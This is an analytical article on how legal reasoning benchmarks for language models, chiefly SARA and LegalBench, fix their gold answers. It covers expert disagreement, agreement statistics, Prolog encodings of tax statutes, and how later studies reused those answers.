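# Expert disagreement and gold answers in legal reasoning benchmarks

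## What are a gold answer and a contested question?

A legal reasoning benchmark is a set of questions about law, with stored answers, that researchers use to measure how well a language model applies legal rules to facts. Each question, together with its facts and any accompanying legal text, is an item. The stored answer is called the gold answer, and a response counts as right only if it matches the gold answer. This works for questions that the law plainly settles but less well for others, because lawyers often disagree and the data sets seldom record their disagreement. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) analysed how the builders of legal data sets handle disagreement among annotators, the people who label the items. In every set examined, the builders had removed all trace of disagreement, and the accompanying publications often gave little information about how they got from the first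 labels to the gold ones.

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) gives a typical short item from SARA, a set of 376 invented tax cases. Alice and Bob marry on April 5th, 2012, and become legally separated under a decree of divorce on September 16th, 2017. Under section 7703(a)(2) of the US tax code, a person legally separated under such a decree does not count as married. The question is whether this section applies to Alice for 2012. The gold answer is no, which SARA labels "Contradiction", because she was not legally separated until 2017.

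That "no" could come from a person's judgement. Someone who knows tax law reads the section and the facts, then writes the answer or checks what a colleague wrote. SARA had a check of this kind. A law professor vetted the cases for coherence and plausibility, according to *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020).

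A gold answer could also be the output of a program. An encoding is a statute rewritten as an executable program, which returns an answer for given facts. SARA's encoding is in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and then runs a query against them. A few lines of code record that a marriage exists, that Alice and Bob are the parties, and when it starts, and the question about Alice becomes the query. Some parts of a statute are easy to encode, such as tax calculations, where no lawyer would dispute the arithmetic. *DeonticBench* (2026), a later benchmark that includes SARA's tax items, pairs each item's label with a reference program. In one of these programs, a surviving spouse owes 15% on taxable income up to $36,900, and above that $5,535 plus 28% of the excess, until the next bracket begins. For $50,000, the formula gives $9,203.

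The answer could instead rest on an official decision by a court or a government department. For Alice, that is a Treasury regulation, *Determination of marital status* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). It determines marital status as of the end of the tax year, unless the spouse dies during the year, and treats spouses who live apart as married unless a decree has legally separated them.

Here the professor, the program and the regulation would all give the same answer, so it hardly matters which of them the benchmark relied on. But if a court had granted Alice an interlocutory decree of divorce in November 2012, a provisional order with the final one still to come, a tax lawyer would have to judge whether she was "legally separated". The program cannot settle this, because somebody must translate the story into Prolog facts before the query runs, and the translator either enters a legal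 separation or leaves it out. The output depends on that choice but doesn't show that anyone made it. A court faced this problem under an earlier tax provision with almost the same wording. In the decision, available in Tax Notes, the court reasoned that the answer depends on marital status under state law, so it examined the decree itself. None of SARA's nine sections contains state family law, so a model given only those sections could not decide the question the way the court did.

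A doubtful gold answer loses a model one mark in a test, but it can do more harm as a training reward. A verifier is a program that rewards a model during training when its answer matches the stored one, which makes answers of that kind more likely. If the stored answer is one side of an open dispute, the model learns to give that side and learns that expressing doubt gets no reward. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe a similar problem in preference data, which records which of several responses people like better. Citing earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, they report that once developers merge the raters' votes into one label, a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether the raters agreed or split. That evidence does not come from statutes or verifiers, but the same thing should happen wherever one label replaces several.

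### Four causes of disagreement

A contested item is one on which competent experts, with the same facts and the same sources and no slips, still give different answers. Researchers in language processing have a broader term, human label variation, which *EVADE* (2025), a paper on detecting annotation errors, applies to different but plausible labels for the same instance. A contested item has to pass a harder test, since the people who differ must know the law and must be working from the same material. Two annotators who give different answers have not yet shown that an item is contested. At least four things could have happened:

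1. One of them slipped. Alice is Bob's stepmother, and an annotator places her under section 152(d)(2)(C), which covers parents, when stepparents are in (D).
2. A fact is missing. A wife moved out at some point in 2001, the law asks about the last six months of that year, and nobody remembers the date.
3. The labelling instruction was unclear. The annotators must work out Alice's tax for 2017, and no one has told them whether to use the benchmark's simplified sections or the tax code in force.
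4. They really do disagree about what the law requires. A customs statute covers "vegetables", and they have to decide whether it covers tomatoes.

Only the tomato example is a contested item. The question reached the US Supreme Court in *Nix v. Hedden*, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite as an example of semantic ambiguity in a statute. The other examples have real counterparts too. GPT-3, an early large language model, made the stepmother mistake in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests. The forgotten date comes from *Lozoya v. Commissioner*, where the US Tax Court found a husband and his son to be honest witnesses, though neither could give the exact day the wife left. The choice between two versions of the tax code arises with SARA, because Holzenberger and colleagues simplified the statutes and warn that the answers are not those of current law.

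Xu and colleagues group misunderstood instructions with sloppiness, as errors that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. For legal items it helps to separate the two, because when an annotator follows an ambiguous instruction, the fault lies with whoever wrote it. A second look usually catches a slip, and the benchmark's author can supply a missing date or rewrite the instruction. These corrections don't help where the statute itself leaves a question open, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable. There, an encoder or benchmark author can only choose a reading, and that choice is a modelling convention.

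Whether an item is contested can also depend on what comes with it. Section 7703(b) lets some married people count as unmarried if, among other conditions, the spouse was "not a member of such household" for the last six months of the year. Nothing in the subsection, as govinfo (the US government's site for official texts) prints it, explains what a member of a household is. In *Elsawah v. Commissioner* a husband argued that his wife had left his household in 1999, when, after an Islamic divorce, she moved into the basement of the family home. Two careful lawyers with only the statute to go on might well differ about the basement. But the Tax Court rejected his argument, and *Lozoya* contains a reference to an earlier ruling, *Becker*, on the same point: even if a marriage is so bad that the husband demands that his wife leave, that is not sufficient while the two of them live under one roof.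 Hand the lawyers those decisions and most of their disagreement should disappear. (That the husband went to court proves little about whether the point was open. He had a tax bill riding on it.)

### Clear cases and the uncertain margin

The usual explanation of why disputes like the one about tomatoes recur comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

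In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he calls this feature of rules their open texture, and he explains why better drafting cannot get rid of it. Lawmakers do not know every combination of circumstances that will turn up. As a result their aim is itself partly unsettled: the people who banned vehicles for the sake of peace in the park had not yet decided how much peace to give up for a child in an electric toy car, because they had never thought of one. Rules of interpretation help, but they consist of general words too and raise the same kind of doubt. So in the margin, on his account, whoever applies the rule has to choose between open alternatives. The choice can be a reasonable one without following from the rule by logic. (Ronald Dworkin denied that such cases leave the law without a right answer.)

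Hart imagines a judge who picks out a few features of the standard vehicle (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient everywhere. The judge must then count the electric toy car as a vehicle, but not the bicycle. A program that encodes a statute needs conditions of this sort before it can run, and someone has to choose them, because logic only determines what follows from them. Hart thought it a vice to freeze meaning in this way, since it settles future cases "in the dark" (*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*). He did not think that everything in law is margin, though. People need rules that they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and over large areas of life they have them. A tax bracket that starts at $36,900 is about as close to pure core as law gets, while "member of such household" has a good deal of margin.

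Holzenberger and colleagues write that the tax code's language has an open texture, which makes it hard for a computer to determine whether a subsection applies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that SARA's designers meant its statutes, facts and questions to avoid semantic ambiguity. Both descriptions of the benchmark can be true if the designers kept their invented facts close to the core of the statutes' meaning.

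### Measuring agreement

To measure expert agreement, researchers ask several experts to label the same items independently and then compute inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the labels match. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that this percentage is misleading when compared across studies, because some matches occur by chance, and how many depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. Two people who choose between yes and no by tossing a coin will agree on about half the items, but only about a third if they choose at random among three equally likely labels.

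Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Chance agreement is the probability that both annotators would answer yes, plus the probability that both would answer no, if each assigned labels at random at their actual rates of yes and no.

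Here are two invented sets of 100 items, each labelled by the same two lawyers.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 85 | 45 |
| Both answer no | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first lawyer answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second lawyer answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided set each lawyer answers yes 90 times and no 10 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In the balanced set each answers yes 50 times and no 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

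The lawyers disagree on ten items in both sets, but kappa is almost twice as high in the balanced set because random labelling would produce 50 disagreements there and only 18 in the lopsided set. Ten disagreements are therefore good evidence that the two lawyers are applying the same standard in the balanced set, but much weaker evidence in the lopsided one. In the lopsided set, each lawyer gives the rare label, "no", to ten items, and only five of those items are the same.

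Kappa falls gently at first as the labels become less balanced, but the drop is severe at the extreme. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a short note that works through the same balanced table, gives a kappa of 0.76 when the agreed yeses outnumber the agreed noes by 2.6 to 1 and agreement is still 90%. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if 95% of items carry one label, two annotators would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. They also mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for reliable labels, and the kappas of the two invented sets fall on opposite sides of it. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the split of the labels isn't reported with it.

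Legal panels often have more than two members, and Fleiss' kappa handles this by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If three lawyers label an item and split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores 0.33. The observed agreement is the average score over all items. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label rates.

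Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number of annotators, even if some experts skipped some items, and it can weight disagreements by size. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between answers, and alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the question is how much tax Alice owes, alpha can count two answers a dollar apart as nearly the same and two answers $10,000 apart as a serious conflict, while Cohen's kappa would treat both pairs as mismatches. Artstein and Poesio caution, however, that a different distance measure gives a different alpha for the same labels.

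High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. These coefficients also do not distinguish between causes of disagreement. The ten disagreements in the balanced set could all come from misread subsections or from questions as open as the one about tomatoes, and kappa would be 0.80 either way.

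## How did SARA fix its answers?

Holzenberger and colleagues published SARA without a kappa or any other measure of agreement. They explain how they chose the statutes, wrote the cases and built the program, but they don't describe two people answering the same case independently. So the reasons to trust a SARA answer have to come from how they produced it, and from what they and later users found when they rechecked the answers.

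### Nine sections and 376 cases

SARA uses nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, the US federal tax statute, chosen from those that Treasury regulations support well. They cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and the unemployment tax that employers pay. The text was cut to about 16 pages by removing very specific provisions, such as those about employing sailors, and references to anything outside the nine sections. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) states in a footnote that Holzenberger, a computer scientist, did all of the editing and wrote all of the cases.

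For each subsection, he wrote two short stories, one to which the subsection applies and one to which it does not, for a total of 276 yes/no cases. He decided on each label first and then chose facts to fit it. This is a sensible way to avoid doubtful cases, since a writer who controls the facts can choose clear ones. But the label reflects what he meant the story to show. If he left out a fact or overlooked a second provision that also applied, the label could be wrong even though lawyers would agree about the law.

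The law professor's vetting came next. Holzenberger and colleagues do not name the professor, though one of them, Blair-Stanek, teaches law. Such vetting would catch a story in which a child is older than her mother. A stricter check would have a second expert answer each question without seeing the label, but they do not report doing this.

In the other 100 cases, the task is to work out how much tax somebody owes. Each case combines two of the yes/no stories, paired at random, with contradictions removed by hand. The answer may depend on any of the nine sections. Answers range from $0 to $2,242,833, with a median of about $17,400.

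### What the perfect score means

The team also translated everything into Prolog by hand. Each subsection became one rule, which is true if the subsection applies. Each story became a list of facts built from 61 basic predicates, which are named properties or relations such as marriage, payment or residence. A concept could become a predicate if the statutes don't define it and English usually expresses it in one word.

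The program answers every case correctly, which proves, as Holzenberger and colleagues say, that a carefully built reasoning engine with perfect understanding of language could solve the data set. It does not show that other experts would agree with the answers. For the yes/no cases, Holzenberger's team wrote the rules and facts so that a single query would return the answer they already wanted. Anyone doing this keeps correcting the program until every answer matches. The test is even weaker for the tax amounts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) describes these liabilities as calculated through the formal versions of the rules and facts, so the program's output is being compared with itself.

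The score is still useful because a mistyped rate or a forgotten cross-reference would probably produce a mismatch on some yes/no case. But it cannot reveal a doubtful reading of the statute if the label and the program are both based on it.

Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) revised SARA in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*. For the new version, SARA v2, they broke the task into smaller steps, such as finding which words in a subsection stand for the taxpayer, and annotated each step by hand "with regular guidance from a legal scholar". They did not add an independent check, and they mention no second annotator or agreement figure. Some of the links between subsections are implicit, and to resolve a few of them the annotators needed the Treasury's regulations, which a model tested on SARA does not get with the statutes.

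In the 2021 paper, Holzenberger and Van Durme also used the 2020 program to label training data. They ran it on every pairing of a subsection with a case outside the test set, which gave them 210 times as much training data. They trained their models on the program's answers, called "silver" labels, before training on the handmade ones. If the program contained a doubtful reading of a rule, the silver labels would have repeated it wherever that rule came up.

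The 2020 paper tested lawyers in only one experiment, which did not involve the tax cases. Two trained lawyers each marked the legal terms in three passages from court opinions, and a term counted as correct if *Black's Law Dictionary* defined it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the terms and avoiding false finds, the lawyers scored 0.26, while a language model trained on the dictionary's choices scored 0.44. The paper attributes the gap to the model having learned the dictionary's standards for what counts as a term, which the lawyers didn't necessarily know, and to the paper's own processing, which had dropped some terms the lawyers tended to mark. Six passages is a very small sample, but the experiment is an example of experts scoring below a model because the gold answers followed a convention that nobody had told them about.

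### The modelling conventions

SARA has conventions of its own, because its statutes leave several things undefined that a program must have. The authors list most of them:

- Every tax year is a calendar year.
- Kinship needs no definition.
- A marriage ends when either spouse dies.
- An event with no stated end is still going on, and an event with no stated start has always been true up to its end.
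- A person's gross income is the sum of all income and payments that the person received.

Some of these conventions are harmless. If Bob dies in June, the program ends the marriage in June, but that need not make Alice unmarried for the year, since section 7703(a)(1), part of one of SARA's nine sections, determines marital status as of the date of death in such cases. Treating the calendar year as the tax year is right for most individuals. The rule on gross income, however, can produce wrong answers. Suppose Alice's mother gives her $10,000 for her birthday and the translator records it as a payment. The program adds it to Alice's gross income, and if she is in the 28% bracket, her tax goes up by $2,800, even though US income tax law generally excludes gifts from the recipient's gross income. A friend's repayment of a loan would cause the same error. The rule does no damage as long as no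 story contains a gift or a loan, and Holzenberger could leave both out because he wrote the stories.

Dates need conventions too. In one tax case, Alice and Bob have shared a principal place of abode "since 2015", and the program's facts set the start date as January 1, 2015. The case is about 2017, so the exact start date doesn't affect the answer. But if someone reused those facts to ask where the couple lived for more than half of 2015, the program would answer as though they had moved in on January 1, even though the story would also be true if they had moved in that November.

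### Seven months at boarding school

Living somewhere is one of the 61 basic predicates, so the program has no definition of it. The missing definition matters for section 7703(b), which treats a married person as unmarried if, among other conditions, the person's household is "the principal place of abode of a child" for more than half of the tax year. Holzenberger and colleagues give this as an example of a provision that requires counting days, but it is hard to know which days to count.

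In an invented case, Alice's son Charlie is at boarding school from January to May 2017, home for the summer, back at school in September and October, and home again in November and December. He spends 212 days at school and 153 at home. In the program below, `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and words that start with a capital letter are variables.

```
days_at_home(charlie, 2017, 153).
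days_at_school(charlie, 2017, 212).

abode_by_presence(Child, Year) :-
    days_at_home(Child, Year, Home),
    Home > 182.5.

abode_with_absences(Child, Year) :-
    days_at_home(Child, Year, Home),
    days_at_school(Child, Year, School),
    Home + School > 182.5.
```

The first rule counts only the days Charlie was there, so the query `abode_by_presence(charlie, 2017)` fails because 153 is less than 182.5. The second rule also counts his time at school, as a temporary absence from home, so the query `abode_with_absences(charlie, 2017)` succeeds because 153 + 212 = 365. If Alice meets the other conditions of section 7703(b), she is married for tax purposes under the first rule and unmarried under the second, which changes the rate table that applies to her.

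Neither rule contains a mistake. The first has support in the statute, which specifies a fraction of the year and so suggests counting. The second fits the ordinary meaning of "abode" as a home, since few people would say that a boy with a bedroom at his mother's has his principal home in a dormitory. Having an argument for each rule doesn't yet make the item contested, because two lawyers would first look for an official rule on temporary absences, and the Treasury's regulations may well settle the point. But someone who has only SARA's 16 pages can't check those regulations.

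If two authors, one holding each of these views, each built a benchmark, one would label Charlie's case "no" and write the first rule, while the other would label it "yes" and write the second. Both could truthfully report that their program scores 100%.

The choice could also be hidden in the facts. Suppose both translators write the same rule, which adds up the days for which the facts record Charlie as living with Alice. One translator records a break in his residence each time he leaves for school, and the other records him as living with her all year. A lawyer who reviewed only the encoded statute would find nothing to object to.

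### OpenAI's tax demonstration

In March 2023 OpenAI presented GPT-4 in a livestream. The presenter pasted in what he called about 16 pages of tax code, followed by seven sentences about a married couple, Alice and Bob, and asked for their total tax for 2018. GPT-4 answered $10,597.68, and OpenAI took this to be correct. Blair-Stanek and colleagues soon pointed out that the facts matched a SARA case word for word, and the pages were SARA's shortened sections of the tax code. The gold answer in SARA's file was $10,598.

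The couple earned $36,991 and $41,990, for a total of $78,981. Subtracting a standard deduction of $24,000 leaves $54,981. In SARA's version of the statute, a couple filing jointly with that taxable income owes $5,535 plus 28% of the excess over $36,900, which is $5,535 + 0.28 × $18,081 = $10,597.68.

Nobody in that position owed this amount in 2018. While editing section 1, Holzenberger had cut subsection (j), which contains the lower rates for 2018 to 2025, but he had kept the larger standard deduction introduced with them. The edited statute therefore combines that deduction with rates from the Clinton era. At the rates in force in 2018, 10% on the first $19,050 and 12% on the rest, the couple owed 1,905 + 0.12 × 35,931 = $6,216.72. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues put subsection (j) back into the prompt, GPT-4 reached that figure.

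Two experts who knew which version to apply would not have disagreed here. The 2020 paper had warned that its answers were not those of current law, but the warning did not travel with the item, and a match with the gold answer then looked like proof that the model could do real taxes. SARA's original scoring rule would not have revealed the problem either. It accepts any amount within $5,000 or 10% of the gold answer, whichever is larger, and the two figures are $4,381 apart. (More recent work on tax programs has partly moved to current law: *Law And Order*, for one, uses 51 tax returns from another benchmark, TaxCalcBench, and the rules for 2025.)

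Blair-Stanek and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on all of SARA. It answered 186 of the 276 yes/no cases correctly, or 67%. On the 100 tax amounts, it came within a dollar on 31 and within 10% on 76, and it asked for more information instead of answering on two. The researchers read its reasoning in the 22 cases where it was off by 10% or more. Every error came from misreading the statute rather than from arithmetic. In ten cases, GPT-4 denied the couple a personal exemption in years when the statute still allowed one.

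They also concluded that ambiguity in the statutes explained none of these errors, since they had designed the cases and edited the sections to avoid it. This is believable for the 22 cases, because the mistakes they describe are plain ones that a second reader would confirm at once. But the reviewers had made the benchmark themselves, and they reviewed only the worst misses. Another 45 answers were wrong by more than a dollar but less than 10%, and GPT-4 got 90 of the yes/no cases wrong, only one of which the article works through.

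### Four cases that the authors changed

Later in 2023, two of the same authors found some ambiguity after all. *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) introduced a third version of SARA, with the Prolog facts revised so that a model could learn to extract them from the stories. This version also changed four of the yes/no cases.

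One of the four cases was labeled "no", meaning that Bob is not Alice's dependent. On a second look, Bob did meet the criteria, as a "qualifying child". The paper describes the old conclusion as ambiguous and possibly wrong. The program had returned the expected "no" because Prolog makes a closed-world assumption, treating whatever it cannot prove from the facts as false, and so it wrongly applied an exception to Alice. Because this faulty inference matched the doubtful label, the case had counted towards the perfect score.

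Two more cases, a pair about another part of the rules on dependents, were "somewhat ambiguous", and the authors added a sentence to each. In the fourth, the answer under the unemployment-tax rules could depend on whether the week starts or ends on Sunday, which varies by country. The authors moved three dates from a Sunday to the Saturday before. This is a better repair than declaring that weeks start on Monday, because the answer no longer depends on the convention.

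Four cases out of 376 is about 1%, which is a good record for a handmade data set. The true share may be higher, because these cases turned up during other work and the paper doesn't describe a systematic search. GPT-4's 67% came from SARA v2, which still had the old wording.

In the same paper, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested a baseline in which the Prolog program received no extracted facts, only the statutes and any statement in a story that a given section applies. It still answered 71% of the 100 yes/no test cases correctly. Without extracted facts, most queries fail, and a failed query counts as "no", which is the gold answer for half of the cases. A correct "no" from the program is therefore weak evidence that its facts are complete.

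### One program, new uses

SARA has since become part of LegalBench, a much larger collection of legal tasks, and researchers have continued to treat its program as the standard. Jurayj and colleagues describe the nine sections as edited to be "self-contained and unambiguous", but they also note that the Prolog translation puts certain facts in one form where several would have been viable. These statements are partly compatible, because two programmers can store a marriage in different ways and get the same tax, so choosing a form need not involve interpreting the law. But the boarding-school case shows that some choices of form do change the answer, and the code does not mark which ones.

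Their experiment used the 100 tax amounts and required answers to be correct to the nearest dollar, so conventions mattered more than they did under the old tolerance. A model could answer directly, write a Prolog program for the statutes and the case, or translate only the case into Prolog, with SARA's own encoded statutes and five similar translated cases as a guide. A program that failed to run properly within ten seconds counted as an abstention. In some versions the system also abstained unless two separate attempts agreed.

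These methods were compared by what their errors would cost a firm that promised to cover them. An overpayment costs its full amount. An underpayment costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall is larger than both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed, and otherwise nothing. An abstention costs $270, which is what the average American spends on filing. The average cost over all cases is the break-even price.

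| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes the whole program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, uses SARA's encoded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1, uses SARA's encoded statutes, two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer must agree with SARA-based program | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

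The abstentions clearly help. GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote its own program than when it answered directly, but the price fell by more than half because it also made fewer expensive mistakes. The abstentions have little to do with legal doubt, though. The system abstains when code crashes or when a model contradicts itself. A model that interprets "abode" the same way twice will pass both checks, however open the question is, and abstaining because the statute was unclear would still cost $270.

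The increase from 53 to 86 correct answers is also hard to interpret. Given SARA's encoding, GPT-5 no longer had to write the rules, which removed much of the work. The encoding also showed how the encoder had handled similar facts, so the experiment cannot separate better legal reasoning from better imitation of the encoder's habits.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used the program to produce new gold answers. They suspected that recent models had seen SARA during training, so they built variants called SARA+. They changed numbers in the statutes, the cases or both, made the same changes in the Prolog version, and ran it to get the new answers. For another group of cases, they had a model paraphrase the story and kept the old answer. They checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand. This method produces many new items without a tax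 expert, and the arithmetic will be right if the program is. But it adds no new legal judgement, so if the original encoder read a provision in a doubtful way, every variant that uses the provision repeats that reading.

The suspicion about training data was well founded. Each model had to pick an original SARA item out of a set that also contained reworded copies. Corrected for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, the lowest estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 90.5%, against 24.5% for the older GPT-4o. The items included their labels, so a model that has memorised a case may have memorised its gold answer too. Its agreement with that answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct.

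On the original SARA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.85% of the yes/no cases correctly without Prolog, the best result in the study. The best result on tax amounts without Prolog was 82.29%, from GPT-5.1. When the models translated the cases into facts and left the rest to SARA's encoded statutes, the best result on tax amounts rose to 90%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On yes/no cases that involve numbers, changing both the statute and the case cut GPT-5's score without Prolog from 98% to 73%, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that combining a model with a symbolic program is more reliable. The result supports this for applying known rules to new numbers. But the same program produced both GPT-5's Prolog answers and the gold answers, so any doubtful reading of the statutes in it affected both and could not show up as an error.

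Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.85% on the study's 272 yes/no cases, so it missed 14. A tax lawyer could read those 14 short cases in an afternoon and sort the misses into misreadings by the model, faulty labels and defensible answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report no such audit, and neither do Jurayj and colleagues for the tax amounts. Most of the misses are probably model errors, as they were for GPT-4 in 2023, but a few bad labels could account for a larger share of the misses as models improve.

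The 172 yes/no cases that involve only concepts, such as who counts as a dependent, would be the best place to start. Twelve models scored between 83% and 92% on these cases when they answered directly. All twelve scored between 76% and 81% when they translated the stories into facts for SARA's program, although their abilities differed enormously on other tasks. The published explanation for the gap is that these cases need only simple reasoning, which gives Prolog little advantage. The models may instead have kept failing on the same thirty or forty stories because their translations did not follow the conventions that the encoded rules require. A list of the cases each model missed would show which explanation is right.

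## How did LegalBench fix its answers?

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) draws its 162 tasks from 36 sources. Each task is a set of items that ask the same kind of question, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. SARA supplies two of the tasks, one for its yes/no cases and one for its tax amounts. Some tasks rework published data sets, others use material that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and the rest are new. Each source had its own way of deciding on answers, so a model's average score over LegalBench covers tasks whose gold answers have very different backing.

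Guha and colleagues deliberately left disagreement out of LegalBench. They write that applying a rule leads to one conclusion when the law and the facts are both clear, but that "reasonable minds may differ" when the facts are unclear or contested. LegalBench covers only the clear situations, and they treat every task as having an objectively correct answer. They list this as a limitation and add that more ambiguous tasks are common in law. A high score on LegalBench was therefore not meant to show that a model can handle contested items.

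It is harder to know whether LegalBench kept such items out. One test would have been to give the finished items to lawyers who had not seen the labels and count the mismatches. The paper reports only, in one sentence and without figures, that submitted tasks were vetted for legal correctness and validity.

### Answers that lawyers wrote

Many of the new tasks resemble exercises from a law course. One is named after *Abercrombie & Fitch v. Hunting World*, a decision that sorts trademarks by how distinctive they are. "Salt" is generic for packaged salt, "Sharp" is descriptive for a television, "Greyhound" is suggestive for a bus service, "Apple" is arbitrary for a software company, and an invented word is fanciful. Guha and colleagues wrote the task's 100 items by hand, drawing on exercises in textbooks and study guides, and they state that the items have a definite answer. They expect a law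 student to do well but report no student scores.

Most of the items are probably as clear as LegalBench says, but one of its printed examples is debatable. The gold answer for "Quick Green", a name for grass seed, is "suggestive". LegalBench defines a descriptive name as one that identifies a quality of the product, and a suggestive name as one that requires the buyer to use some imagination. "Quick Green" more or less describes a seed that turns green quickly, so a trademark lawyer could choose "descriptive" without having misread anything.

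Another task uses 60 clauses from real loan agreements. In 2016 the retailer J.Crew moved valuable intellectual property into a new subsidiary, beyond the reach of its lenders, and then borrowed against it. Lenders responded with clauses called "J.Crew blockers". LegalBench counts a clause as a blocker if it prohibits transfers of intellectual property to such subsidiaries, or requires the lenders' consent for transfers to any subsidiary. Guha and colleagues write that having legal experts label each clause eliminated ambiguity. One clause they print bans the transfers except in deals that have "a bona fide business purpose" and are not a way of raising finance. The definition does not specify how wide an exception can be before a clause no longer counts as a ban, and two finance lawyers might set that limit differently.

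A single attorney wrote the consumer contracts task, drafting 200 yes/no questions about the terms of service of the 20 most visited US websites, ten for each site, and then rewording every question to make it harder to read. One question asks whether other users can still see a person's content 30 days after that person has asked to delete it. The gold answer is no, which follows from the main rule in the terms because deletion begins within 30 days and hides the content while it is under way. But the terms also list exceptions, including content that other people have reused under the licence and not deleted. A careful lawyer would want to answer "usually not", but the task only allows yes or no. Because every question appears in two wordings, a doubtful label counts twice.

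For these three tasks, Guha and colleagues report no second, independent set of labels, no agreement figure and no rule for settling ties. They also don't say how many experts labelled the loan clauses.

The hearsay task has 100 short items, each with a piece of evidence and the issue it bears on. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Suppose Carol said that Bob robbed a bank. Her words are hearsay if a lawyer offers them to prove that Bob did it, but not if the issue is whether Carol could still speak after an accident, since it then doesn't matter whether she was right. A writer who picks examples as clearly different as these can be confident of the labels.

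Personal jurisdiction is less clear-cut. A model must decide whether a court in a particular place has power over a defendant, given where the defendant lives, what dealings the defendant had with the state, and what the claim is about. The amount of dealings can vary widely, so an item is clear only if its writer gave the defendant either many or almost none. The task has 54 items, each worth nearly two percentage points of plain accuracy, so three doubtful labels would be enough to reverse the order of two models that are five points apart.

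Some tasks also require a model to explain its answer. A person with legal training read every explanation and checked it for errors and for the inferences needed to reach the conclusion. To make the grading repeatable, the authors wrote an answer guide listing the required inferences for each item. Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts the benchmark's site, offers the guide as a manual gradebook. The guide makes grading more uniform, but it also makes one person's view of what a good legal argument must contain part of the gold answer.

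### Answers from rules and official decisions

Six tasks concern diversity jurisdiction, which lets US federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. The simplest task has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim. The hardest has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. Each task has exactly 306 items, which suggests that the authors generated them from templates. Each item states the parties' citizenships and the amounts, so lawyers have little to disagree about because a few comparisons and additions produce the answer.

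But in a real lawsuit, citizenship can be the difficult part. Guha and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company, BusinessMart, that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The court needs to know its principal place of business, which is California because the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that the phrase means the place where a company's senior officers direct its activities. Without that ruling, a lawyer could make a decent case for Texas. The diversity items skip this step by stating the citizenship, much as SARA's translator settles whether a couple is married by entering the marriage as a fact.

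Courts and official bodies supply other gold answers. One task has 300 yes/no questions about judicial ethics, based on guidance from New York's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics. The guidance is a good basis for gold answers because the questions are about what it requires, not what lawyers think of it. The answers may need updating if the committee changes its guidance.

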